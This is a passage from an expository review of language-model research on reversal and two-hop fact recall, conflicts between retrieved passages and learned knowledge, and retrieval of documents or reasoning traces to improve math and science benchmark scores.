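Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on invented facts, then used reinforcement learning to reward thinking that led to correct answers. When a question required combining two learned facts, the model did about as well as one with all the documents in its prompt. The skill carried over to a second set of facts that was not used in the reinforcement learning. Adding written-out inferences to the training data, as Lampinen and colleagues had done, did not improve results on the second set.

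Thinking helped much less with pure reversals. In the two-hop example, the question mentions Russ, and each fact leads to the next. But when the question is which celebrity swam with the mythical Kraken, the stored fact begins with the celebrity's name, so the model would need the answer to start recalling the fact.

The model worked around this by guessing names and checking them. In one successful trace, it recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards and Maxwell Alderwood wrote mysteries, rejected all three, and went through many more candidates. This works only if the model guesses the right name and then remembers the right description. Accuracy on a single attempt remained low, even though the researchers had trained the model to produce names from a list of only 120.

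A search engine can find the sentence about the Kraken from either the name or the description, without guessing, because the sentence contains both. Retrieval should therefore keep more of its advantage on reversals than on two-hop questions, where thinking can provide most of the same benefit.

### How much of the gap remains

The reversal problem is much milder in recent models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without thinking, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. Thinking cut the difference from 9 points to 2. Other pages in GPT-5's training data may state many of these facts the other way round, so the results don't show that it has become better at reversing facts.

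Calderon and colleagues argue that models hold the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. They cite the finding that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. But multiple choice makes reversal unnecessary. A model choosing which of four bands first played at a certain club can recall what it knows about each band, going from band to club as it did when it learned the fact. In the Kraken trace, the model followed the same procedure, except that it had to come up with the candidates itself.

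For two-hop questions, the gap depends heavily on the facts involved. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used real facts but excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Without writing out steps, the best models combined the facts successfully 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. The strongest models of 2026 do considerably better on such questions and can answer some three-hop ones, although their accuracy still drops as hops are added.

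When these models can reason step by step before answering, they can usually write out the intermediate answer to a two-hop question. Retrieval then adds little if the model can recall both facts. It can still help when one fact is hard to recall, or when the model can recall it only in the opposite direction from the one the question requires.

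## Retrieved text that contradicts what the model learned

When a retrieved passage agrees with what a model has learned, researchers cannot tell from the answer alone which of the two the model used. To find out, they can create a knowledge conflict by taking a question the model already answers correctly without the passage, such as what the capital of France is, and asking it again with a passage that names Rome. The model has followed the passage if it answers "Rome" and kept its learned answer if it still answers "Paris".

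The results vary widely. In some experiments models follow almost every false passage, and in others they reject most of them.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made their false passages by *entity substitution*, which replaces every mention of the answer with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Longpre and colleagues summarized such results with a memorization ratio:

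$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions where the model gives the original answer and p_s the share where it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 30 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 20, the ratio is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%.

The main models were versions of the language model T5, fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. The version trained on Google queries rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. The version trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. For questions like those in training, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest, with 11 billion weights.

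Much of this came from fine-tuning. Each training question came with one retrieved passage. When that passage lacked the answer, the model could get the question right only by memorizing the answer. Models trained on less relevant passages memorized more. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions but 1.5% on questions whose answers had never appeared in training. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on training questions to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also attributed the memorization almost entirely to fine-tuning, and found little of it in systems that read many passages at once.

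Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, without fine-tuning them. These models also tended to keep their learned answers when names in the passages were swapped, so fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues suggested that the models did this because the swaps made the passages incoherent. One passage named London as the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, which pointed to the original answer.

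The researchers then had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the false answers. One claimed that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited its royal palace and a government website. When given two such passages, ChatGPT kept its original answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. When GPT-4 saw one passage supporting each answer, it kept its original answer 65.4% of the time.

Since the models were the same in both tests, the way the passages were written must explain much of the change. The models' high rate of following the passages is less alarming because the researchers had instructed them to answer from the evidence. The new passages also gave the right answer to some questions that the models had originally got wrong.

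### How wrong the passage is, and how sure the model is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong the retrieved text was. They collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and altered the answer in the document accompanying each question. They multiplied most numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, and changed names either slightly ("Bob Green" to "Rob Greene") or absurdly ("Bob Green" to "Blob Lawnface").

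Models followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own. For example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, when the right answer was 30 mg. It adopted the document's answer when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

When the model's original answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both adopted its answer about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling correct documents from incorrect ones, not just less likely to adopt their answers.

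Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answers, which Wu and colleagues measured by the average probability that a model gave to the answer's tokens. For each 10-point rise in this probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

They then used these probabilities to choose between the closed-book answer and the answer given with the document. Answers given with a document nearly always had high probabilities, so they ranked each answer against others produced the same way and compared the ranks. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the rate at which the model wrongly rejected a correct document from 2.1% to 8.5%. That tradeoff was worthwhile in a test with so many false documents, but would be less so where most documents are right.

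### Do three regimes explain the disagreement?

All of these experiments used models that are now out of date. A 2026 study by Jeripity Venkata, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer models and proposed an explanation for the conflicting results. It argues that earlier researchers had studied three different situations:

- The model sees a single passage, and the quality of the passage matters most.
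- The model's own answer is also in play, and how well it knows the fact matters most.
- The instructions settle which source to use, and this outweighs everything else.

The experiments used 450 PopQA questions, each paired with a one-sentence false answer such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In the first condition, the model received only this sentence and the question. In the second, its closed-book answer appeared as its earlier reply, followed by a message that a new source contradicted it. The third used 100 of the questions and included instructions to rely either on the document or on the model's own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of false sentences that each model followed.

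| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it almost every time. The effect of the instructions is the study's most convincing result, because the questions and false sentences stayed the same. It also helps explain the earlier findings, since Xie and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both told the model to answer from the supplied text.

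Results from the second condition partly support the idea that models are less likely to abandon their answers about well-known facts. GPT-5.5 switched answers on 94.6% of questions about the least popular subjects but only 71.0% of those about the most popular. Gemini's rate hardly varied with popularity. However, the second condition differed from the first in two ways, because the model saw both its earlier answer and a warning that the new source disagreed. The warning alone may have made the model more cautious.

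Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false sentence replaced one wrong answer with another.

The study's explanation for why Longpre and colleagues' results differ from Xie and colleagues' is weaker still. It attributes the difference to the coherence of the passages, but the study acknowledges that it never varied coherence, and most of the models followed its own false sentences even though these came with no supporting evidence. A model may therefore follow a false passage as long as nothing in it suggests the original answer. The explanation also overlooks how fine-tuning changed the T5 models.

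The study also gets some details wrong. It reports that models in the 2021 experiments ignored the document about 47% of the time "across seven models", but Longpre and colleagues do not give that figure. For another of the contradictions it claims to resolve, it cites a paper by Augenstein but gives the identifier of the paper by Xie and colleagues. The two experiments in the Xie paper already contain both of the supposedly conflicting results. The three situations are a useful reminder to compare similar cases, but the study doesn't establish that they account for the disagreement.

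### The wording of the question

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller made the missing comparison between bare statements and coherent passages in *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026). They tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. They prompted each model with either a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", or a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. All 31 models gave the false answer more often with the passage, with a median increase of 19 percentage points and a range of 1 to 57.

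Extra length could have caused this, so the researchers also put a paragraph about plant cells between the bare statement and the question. In Pythia, an older family of models, adding this paragraph often worked as well as the coherent passage. In the newer families the effect was inconsistent, and in some models it strongly favored the learned answer. Coherence therefore seems to matter apart from length, as Xie and colleagues had argued.

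The wording of the question could matter far more. Qwen3-14B never gave the learned capital when the prompt ended with a standard question, but with the same false statement it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same words for another country). The models continued these prompts as plain text, without their usual chat format or any room to think first. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, but an experiment with a single question format cannot measure how much a model relies on its memory in general.

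Larger models generally kept their learned answers more often. Most models also kept them more often for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not. These two models were trained on 36 trillion tokens and may have learned about even the rarely mentioned countries so well that frequency no longer mattered. Alternatively, the word counts that Fouilhé and colleagues used may not reflect the models' training data.

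Popularity may not be the best predictor of whether a model accepts text that contradicts what it learned. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reviews experiments with facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that depend on one's point of view. Models were easier to persuade about facts that never change, which is surprising because their training data contained several answers for the changing ones. This difference predicted the models' behavior better than popularity did.

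Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect when using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a sign of change. But most of the questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the edits could have been to any part of the entry. The two results are therefore compatible, though nobody has a good explanation for the first.

### Heads that recall and heads that copy

Each layer of a language model contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to the position where the model writes next. To see how models resolve these conflicts, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) examined whether individual heads pushed a model towards the capital city it had memorized or the one in its prompt.

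Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how GPT-2 XL, a small older model with 1,200 attention heads, handles text that contradicts what it learned. They gave it statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" and blocked the flow of information from particular words. In the earlier layers, the final position took in what the question was asking. In the later layers, it drew the learned answer mainly from the word "France" and the false one from "Rome".

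Jin and colleagues called the heads that retrieve the learned answer *memory heads* and those that copy from the prompt *context heads*. Across eight models, disabling context heads raised the average use of the learned answer from 49.7% to 93.7%, and disabling memory heads raised the average use of the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

These labels depended on the type of conflict. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested the model Gemma-2b with swapped names and with coherent false passages. They picked the four heads whose removal most favored the prompt's answer when names were swapped. With coherent passages, removing two of these heads had the opposite effect. Removing one of them raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 points with swapped names but lowered it by 17 points with coherent passages.

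A head can switch roles because it works on whatever the earlier layers pass to it. For the same reason, the effects of removing several heads don't add up. With coherent false passages, the probability of the learned answer was 0.03. Removing the three most helpful heads raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li, Chen and Tong also showed mathematically how training could give one head both roles. Their simplified model learns two tasks. One is to recall a fact about a subject, and the other is to repeat the word that followed an earlier appearance of the current word. A single head in the second layer can learn both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the head produces the learned answer if

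$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

and otherwise copies from the prompt. C₂ sets how strongly the head attends to the subject, and C₄ how strongly it then outputs the stored fact. C₁ and C₃ do the same for the word to be copied. For example, if C₃ and C₄ are equal, the head recalls the fact whenever C₂ is larger than C₁. In a real model these strengths would vary with the prompt, so a different passage could tip the same head from recalling to copying. The proof covers only a tiny model, however, and larger ones may work differently.

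Later work also casts doubt on the idea of a fixed switch between memory and context. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied contradictions within a model's own learned knowledge and traced them to the last few layers. It tentatively concludes that different circuits retrieve different answers, and that the prompt determines which circuit produces the strongest signal.

### What a model should do

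A model should not always follow the passage or always trust its memory. The right choice depends on how sure it is and how reliable the source is. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and the model's knowledge makes A 80% likely and B 20% likely. A source that is right 90% of the time says B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B is now

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

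so the model should switch to B. If it had been 95% sure of A, the probability of B would be 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32, and it should keep A. With two possible answers, the turning point comes when the model's confidence in its own answer equals the reliability of the source, here 90%.

The source deserves more weight when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, so that it gives B by mistake only 1% of the time. Then even a model that had assigned 95% probability to A and 5% to B should raise B to about 83% (0.045/0.0545). This reasoning fails if someone planted the passage, because that person would have chosen B on purpose.

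By this standard, the models in the ClashEval experiments sensibly rejected absurd values, since an absurd answer starts with a very low probability. A second copy of a sentence adds no evidence, yet when Fouilhé and colleagues stated the same false capital twice, Pythia models of every size favored it 85–97% of the time.

The calculation also needs an accurate estimate of the model's confidence. In the ClashEval experiments, GPT-4o gave its closed-book answers an average probability of 67.5%, but only 46.7% of them were right. A model this overconfident will reject too many good documents if it uses its own probabilities without correcting them.

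Most experiments on these conflicts supply a false passage for every question, so it is hard to judge from them how reliable retrieved text usually is. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in text retrieved for real claims, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models resist the supplied text. Following retrieved text by default may therefore work well in ordinary use, even though it fails badly on tests built from false passages.

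Developers can train a system to weigh some of these considerations. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, give the model three scores along with the question: how relevant the passage is, how factually consistent it is, and how likely the model is to know the answer itself. With this method, the rate at which misleading passages overrode correct knowledge was 29.3 points lower than with ordinary prompting, and the rate at which good passages filled gaps was 21.4 points higher. None of the three scores accounts for where the passage came from, although a medical reference book deserves more trust than an anonymous post.

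The model can also tell the user about the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five recent models do this, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They selected 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and generated a plausible document supporting a wrong answer to each. Given these documents, the models gave the wrong answer in most cases. Across these questions and two older question sets, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

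Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, although this doesn't show that mentioning it helped. Models sometimes noticed a conflict without mentioning it to the user. Gemini and the two open models pointed out the contradiction considerably more often in their thinking than in the explanation they gave.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks based on the false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high. Both responses protect the reader better than silently repeating the error, but completing the task with a correction also gives the user something usable.

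### What a conflict shows about supply

A model can repeat a false answer from a passage even when it has learned the right one. In tests by Li, Chen and Tong, Gemma-2b named 94.1% of capitals correctly without a passage, but only 1.1% with a coherent false one. The researchers then ran the model twice on each prompt. They saved the output of selected attention heads on the first run and used it to adjust the same heads on the second. Accuracy returned to 93.0%, which indicates that the false passage had kept the model from giving answers it had already learned.

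If a model can follow a false passage despite having learned the correct answer, it must also be able to follow a true passage whose answer it had already learned. A model that uses a passage may therefore not have needed it. Conflict experiments show which source determined the answer, but whether the passage supplied knowledge depends on what the model would have lacked without it.

Sometimes a model follows a passage because it has no competing knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name the author of any book in their test without help, so these models were not overriding anything they could recall when they gave the false author from the prompt. Without a closed-book test, a researcher could not distinguish this from a model setting aside what it knew.

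Rejecting a retrieved document is better evidence that a model has its own answer, but the same model can still depend on retrieval for other questions. In the ClashEval experiments, GPT-4o rejected many of the altered documents, but on questions about recent news it got only 8.8% right without a document and 97.1% right with the correct one.

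## Retrieving documents and retrieving worked solutions

A retrieved passage can state the answer to a question about a capital city or a drug dose, but rarely to a competition mathematics problem, where the model has to work the answer out. Retrieval might still help by supplying a formula or a worked solution to a similar problem, but early experiments on reasoning showed little evidence of this.

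*Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) uses questions that can be answered only by combining several statements. To work out what type of body Phobos is, for example, a system needs the statements that Phobos orbits Mars, that Mars is a planet and that moons orbit planets. Retrievers look for text that resembles the question, and the statements about planets and moons barely resemble it. Even when the researchers specified how many statements to fetch, the best retriever's accuracy was only 47%.

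The language models also reasoned poorly. Flan-T5, a model with about 250 million weights, answered 19% of the questions correctly when the retriever had missed a needed statement and 34% when it had found them all. Grading by word overlap was harsh, so the true figures are probably higher. The experiment used small models and gave each question its own set of at most 25 statements, so it provides little evidence about whether a large library could help a stronger model with harder problems.

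### A broader library

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, argued that earlier systems searched the wrong collections. Many used only Wikipedia, which covers too little of what reasoning-intensive benchmarks test. The main alternative, a web collection, needed more than 12 terabytes of memory to search quickly.

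Lyu and colleagues' own collection, CompactDS, has 639 million documents from 12 sources. It includes web pages, two copies of Wikipedia, books, educational text extracted from PDFs, mathematical pages and proofs, academic papers, computer code and discussion forums. They kept it manageable mainly by filtering the web pages for quality and educational value, which cut the web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion.

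The documents still make about 1.9 billion passages of 256 words. Each passage has a vector of 768 numbers, and storing them all at full precision would take more than five terabytes. The system therefore searches in two stages:

- It cuts each vector into 256 short pieces and replaces each piece with a code for the closest match on a fixed list. The compressed vectors fit into 456 gigabytes of memory, and a quick, approximate search of them picks out 1,000 candidates.
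- A larger encoder then compares the question with the full vectors of these candidates and keeps the best three or ten.

Most of the benefit of the second stage comes from the larger encoder. When Lyu and colleagues re-ranked the candidates with full vectors from the original encoder instead, average accuracy did not improve.

With ten passages, Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, improved from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, which has ten-option questions from 14 subjects, and from 46.9% to 55.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved much less, from 29.9% to 32.4%, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2026) later published the study at a conference under the same title. In that version, the relative gain on MMLU Pro was almost the same (34% instead of 33%), but the relative gain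 fell from 19% to 14% on MATH and rose from 14% to 26% on GPQA.

On MMLU Pro, where the passages produced a large gain, the model had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning, whereas on MATH and GPQA it reasoned step by step. Letting it reason on MMLU Pro might have produced some of the same gain without the passages.

Stronger models gained less. Llama 3.3 70B improved by 7.6 points on MMLU Pro and 4.7 on MATH, but got worse on GPQA in all three sciences, falling from 50.8% to 45.4% in chemistry. However, QwQ-32B, a model trained to think at length, improved from 58.1% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA.

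### Facts or similar problems

Lyu and colleagues also searched each source separately, which gives a rough idea of what kind of text helped. They used only the compressed vectors and three passages, so these scores are somewhat lower. Educational text alone raised MMLU Pro accuracy to 47.4%, almost as high as all the sources together (47.7%), but slightly lowered the MATH score. The mathematical pages and proofs raised the MATH score to 52.7%, more than all the sources together (50.3%). No other source raised the MATH score by more than 1.5 points.

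Wikipedia contains many of the theorems that competition problems rely on, yet retrieving from it helped little on MATH. This suggests that solved problems mattered more than statements of theorems. But the retriever may instead have failed to find the right theorem from the wording of a problem, as happened with Phobos.

The retrieved passages that Lyu and colleagues print include both stated answers and worked solutions. One MMLU Pro question asks which of several tasks hash tables, a way of storing data, are bad at. The most useful passages gave the answer, which is finding all entries within a range. For a GPQA question about excited hydrogen atoms in the atmosphere of Sirius, the system found a forum thread in which a student works through nearly the same problem for another star, with the formula that solves both.

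It can be hard to separate a fact from a method in a retrieved passage. One MATH problem asks for the volume of a sphere that fits exactly inside a cylinder of volume 60. The retrieved forum post derives the general result that the cylinder's volume is 3/2 times the sphere's, so Llama 3.1 8B only has to divide 60 by 3/2 to get 40. The post supplies a fact, shows a method and does most of the reasoning. The model may have been able to produce both volume formulas without the post, in which case the post mainly helped by combining them.

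These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often each kind of passage helped. Testing this requires a library of solutions.

### Retrieving another model's thinking

In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a library from thinking traces, the saved records of a model's thinking on a problem. The traces came from Gemini-2-thinking, an older Google model, which had worked through about 59,000 problems, roughly 90% of them mathematical. The researchers split the traces into 512-token chunks. For each new problem, they retrieved the three most similar chunks and told the model solving it to use any helpful hints and strategies in them.

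They compared this with many other kinds of text on three stronger models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Text added to the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Random passages | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Mathematical web pages | 85.0 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
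| Computer code from GitHub | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| CompactDS | 88.3 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Live web search | 83.3 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Final solutions | 81.7 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
| Whole thinking traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Chunks of thinking traces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |

The control passages, drawn at random from the general collections, helped none of the models on AIME and changed GPQA Diamond scores by at most one point. Extra text in the prompt therefore does not explain the gains from traces, although meaningless filler in a model's own thinking can improve its recall of facts.

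Retrieving relevant web text did not help consistently. Mathematical pages lowered all three AIME scores, although a collection of mostly the same pages had helped Llama 3.1 8B on MATH more than any other source. An explanation that helps a weaker model with easier problems may only distract a stronger one.

Arabzadeh and colleagues attribute the advantage of traces to the record of how the model reached its solution. The final solutions come from the same 59,000 problems, so retrieving them tests whether seeing a related solved problem is enough. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, final solutions account for 15 of the 26.7 points gained with chunks of traces, so the thinking may have added the rest. This pattern did not hold on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where final solutions raised Gemini's score from 45.1% to 56.4% and chunks of traces raised it only to 48.0%.

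The researchers also had a small model rewrite each trace as a list of steps, a summary of the main ideas or a set of warnings about likely mistakes. They describe these versions as consistently better than the raw traces. On AIME, however, GPT-OSS-120B did better with raw chunks than with any of the three, and GPT-5 solved only one more problem with the best version than with the chunks.

The rewritten traces made a clearer difference to smaller models on MATH. Raw chunks lowered the score of Mathstral-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, from 47.5% to 45.0%, while lists of steps raised it to 61.1%. A list of steps covers the whole solution, including the step that matters, which a 512-token fragment can easily miss. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.6 points from the lists and had gained 9 points from CompactDS in the earlier study, so good documents were apparently about as useful as traces for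 this model.

### Three problems out of sixty

The two editions of AIME have only 60 problems between them, so GPT-5's improvement from 86.7% to 91.7% amounts to three problems. If traces made no real difference and exactly three results changed by chance between runs, all three would change for the better one time in eight. If more results changed, with some going each way, a net gain of three would be even more likely. In the same table, GPT-5 also solved three more problems when its prompt contained computer code from GitHub, which is another sign that the gain from traces may be due to chance.

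Arabzadeh and colleagues describe their AIME scores as averages over eight answers per problem, which would make them more precise than scores from a single run. Such averages would usually include fractions of a problem, yet every AIME score in their tables corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 60. The scores look as if each problem was counted as either right or wrong, so it is safer to treat them as no more precise than scores from a single run.

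Gemini 2.5 Flash went from solving 32 problems to solving 48, a change far too large to be luck. On the larger benchmarks, the gains were small. With chunks of traces, GPT-5 answered two more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and solved seven more of the 202 programming problems. The evidence that traces help is therefore strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one competition and weak for GPT-5.

### Answers that ran out of room

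Gemini's large gain may partly reflect a limit on response length. Arabzadeh and colleagues generally limited responses to 16,000 tokens, and a model that reaches this limit before giving its final answer scores nothing, however good its reasoning was.

This happens in the example the paper uses to illustrate its method. In an AIME 2026 problem, two sets of whole numbers are cousins if they have no numbers in common and their members can be paired so that each pair differs by exactly 1. The task is to find the smallest possible size of a set with exactly 4,040 cousins. Without retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash started correctly, but all eight attempts broke off mid-sentence. With retrieval, seven of eight were correct.

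The retrieved text in this example consisted of warnings drawn from other problems, with advice not to treat sets as made of simple building blocks and to try claims on concrete cases. The key to the problem is that a set splits into separate blocks, and each block of k numbers multiplies the number of cousins by k + 1. Since 4,040 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101, the blocks have sizes 1, 1, 1, 4 and 100, which add up to 107. None of this was in the warnings that the researchers print, so Gemini must have worked it out itself. If the text helped, it did so by eliciting reasoning, perhaps only by leading the model to an answer before it ran out of tokens.

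Several other results fit this explanation. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 fell from 83.8% to 52.0% when the traces came from GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70.7% to 34.3% with passages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Drops this large in strong models seem more likely to come from unfinished answers, or answers that the grading program couldn't read, than from misleading passages. Many of the errors in the older experiments with random documents were also unfinished or unreadable answers.

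Cost figures give mixed evidence on whether the models wrote shorter answers. With the best rewritten traces, GPT-5's average cost per question fell by about 15% despite the longer prompt, so it must have written less. Gemini's cost rose, but its answers to AIME problems may still have become shorter, because the averages combine all three benchmarks and include the cost of reading the retrieved text. Counting the unfinished answers in each condition, or repeating the test with a much higher limit, would show how much of the gain came from finishing in time.

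### Thirty-two million procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) allowed about twice as many tokens and found that retrieved traces often lowered accuracy. Qwen3-32B solved 78.9% of the AIME 2024 problems without retrieval, 68.3% when its prompt included the openings of three related traces, and 62.9% when it included a summary of one. This would be expected if traces help mainly when tokens are scarce, but the two studies also used different models and split the traces differently, so the token limit may not be the reason.

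Their system, Reasoning Memory, breaks each trace into smaller questions and has a model write a short general procedure for each. For example, the procedure for converting a number from base b to base 10 is to multiply each digit by a power of b and add the results. The library holds 32 million of these question-procedure pairs. For a new problem, the system starts the model's thinking with a sentence that leads it to write a search query for a similar, more basic problem. The system then inserts a retrieved procedure into the model's thinking as a hint.

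In the larger setting, the system retrieves ten procedures for each problem, generates three answers with each procedure, and keeps eight of the 30, mostly those with the shortest thinking. Answers with shorter thinking tend to be correct more often, so this selection alone can raise the score. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the system with one that also generates 30 answers and keeps eight with short thinking, but retrieves nothing.

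Averaged over three models and six sets of problems, accuracy was 50.0% with ordinary sampling, 54.9% with the selection of short answers, and 59.8% with Reasoning Memory. About half of the total gain therefore came from generating and selecting answers, which doesn't require retrieved procedures. Retrieval accounted for the rest, adding about 7 points for OpenThinker3-7B but less than 3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

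Writing the search query could itself have helped, since it requires the model to identify the type of problem. To test this, Wu and colleagues had the models write the query but gave them no procedure. OpenThinker3-7B scored 54.7% on AIME 2024 this way, compared with 75.8% with procedures. For the Llama version, the difference was only 2 points, less than one of the competition's 30 problems.

Ordinary documents did worse than procedures overall. CompactDS lowered the average score of all three models, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 63.4% to 50.7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that documents suit thinking models poorly. They write that the CompactDS researchers, Lyu and colleagues, had not tested such models, but Lyu and colleagues had tested QwQ-32B, which improved. Pages from Google also raised Qwen3-32B's average slightly, and they raised its AIME 2025 score from 58.6% to 76.7%, the same as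 Reasoning Memory with eight attempts. Documents can evidently help a thinking model, though less reliably than procedures.

### Hints about facts and hints about procedures

Documents and procedures differ in length, source and relevance as well as in content, so Wu and colleagues also ran a more direct comparison. They had GPT-5.2 write two short hints for each problem, one giving general facts, such as definitions and theorems, and the other describing how to approach problems of that type. Neither hint was supposed to contain the answer or any calculations.

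Both kinds of hint helped, and procedures helped slightly more. Across six models, the average gain was between 2 and 12 points with facts and between 3 and 13 with procedures. The two gains differed by at most about 3 points for any model. Facts helped more in 4 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and three of those were on AIME, where one might expect strategy to matter most.

The factual hints in this comparison are also closer to procedures than facts usually are. GPT-5.2, which is much stronger than the models given its hints, chose the facts after reading the problem. When a hint contains only one theorem, the model can infer that it should use that theorem, whereas someone reading a textbook page has to choose among many. Much of the benefit of the factual hints may therefore have come from GPT-5.2's selection of the facts. QwQ-32B, which needed the least guidance, gained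 less than 3 points on average from either kind of hint.

### Copies of the test questions

Retrieval can also raise scores by finding the test question itself, with its solution. Researchers try to prevent this by deleting text that overlaps with the benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues and Arabzadeh and colleagues both compared runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens. If A is the set of such runs in the question and B the set in another text, their overlap is

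$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Lyu and colleagues deleted paragraphs with an overlap above 70%, and Arabzadeh and colleagues deleted samples with an overlap above 5%.

This measure works poorly when the texts differ in length. A 60-word question contains 48 runs of 13 words. If a 200-word paragraph contains the full question followed by its solution, the paragraph has 188 runs and the overlap is 48/188, or about 26%, so the CompactDS filter would keep the paragraph. The average trace in the other study has 1,641 words. If a trace of that length contained the full question, the overlap would be 48/1,629, or about 3%, below even the stricter limit.

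Leaked questions still don't seem to explain the main results. When Lyu and colleagues applied their filter, scores on MATH went up. For Google results they used a stricter rule, deleting any paragraph that shared a 13-word run with the question. This lowered Google's score on MMLU Pro from 46.4% to 42.8%, which made the comparison unfair to Google, but CompactDS scored 53.1%, well above Google's score even before the deletions.

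For the thinking traces, dates give better protection than word matching, because the AIME 2025 and 2026 problems came out after the collections from which the researchers took their 59,000 problems. GPQA is older, so dates don't protect it. In live search, Wu and colleagues found that Google often returned pages with the answers to the test problems, so they excluded everything published after 2023.

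Filtering by date or matching words cannot remove an older problem that uses the same idea with different numbers. A retrieval system can legitimately benefit from such problems, just as a student benefits from practicing on past papers. But a model that adapts the solution to a nearly identical problem needs much less reasoning of its own than one that takes only a general hint.

### When a method is new knowledge

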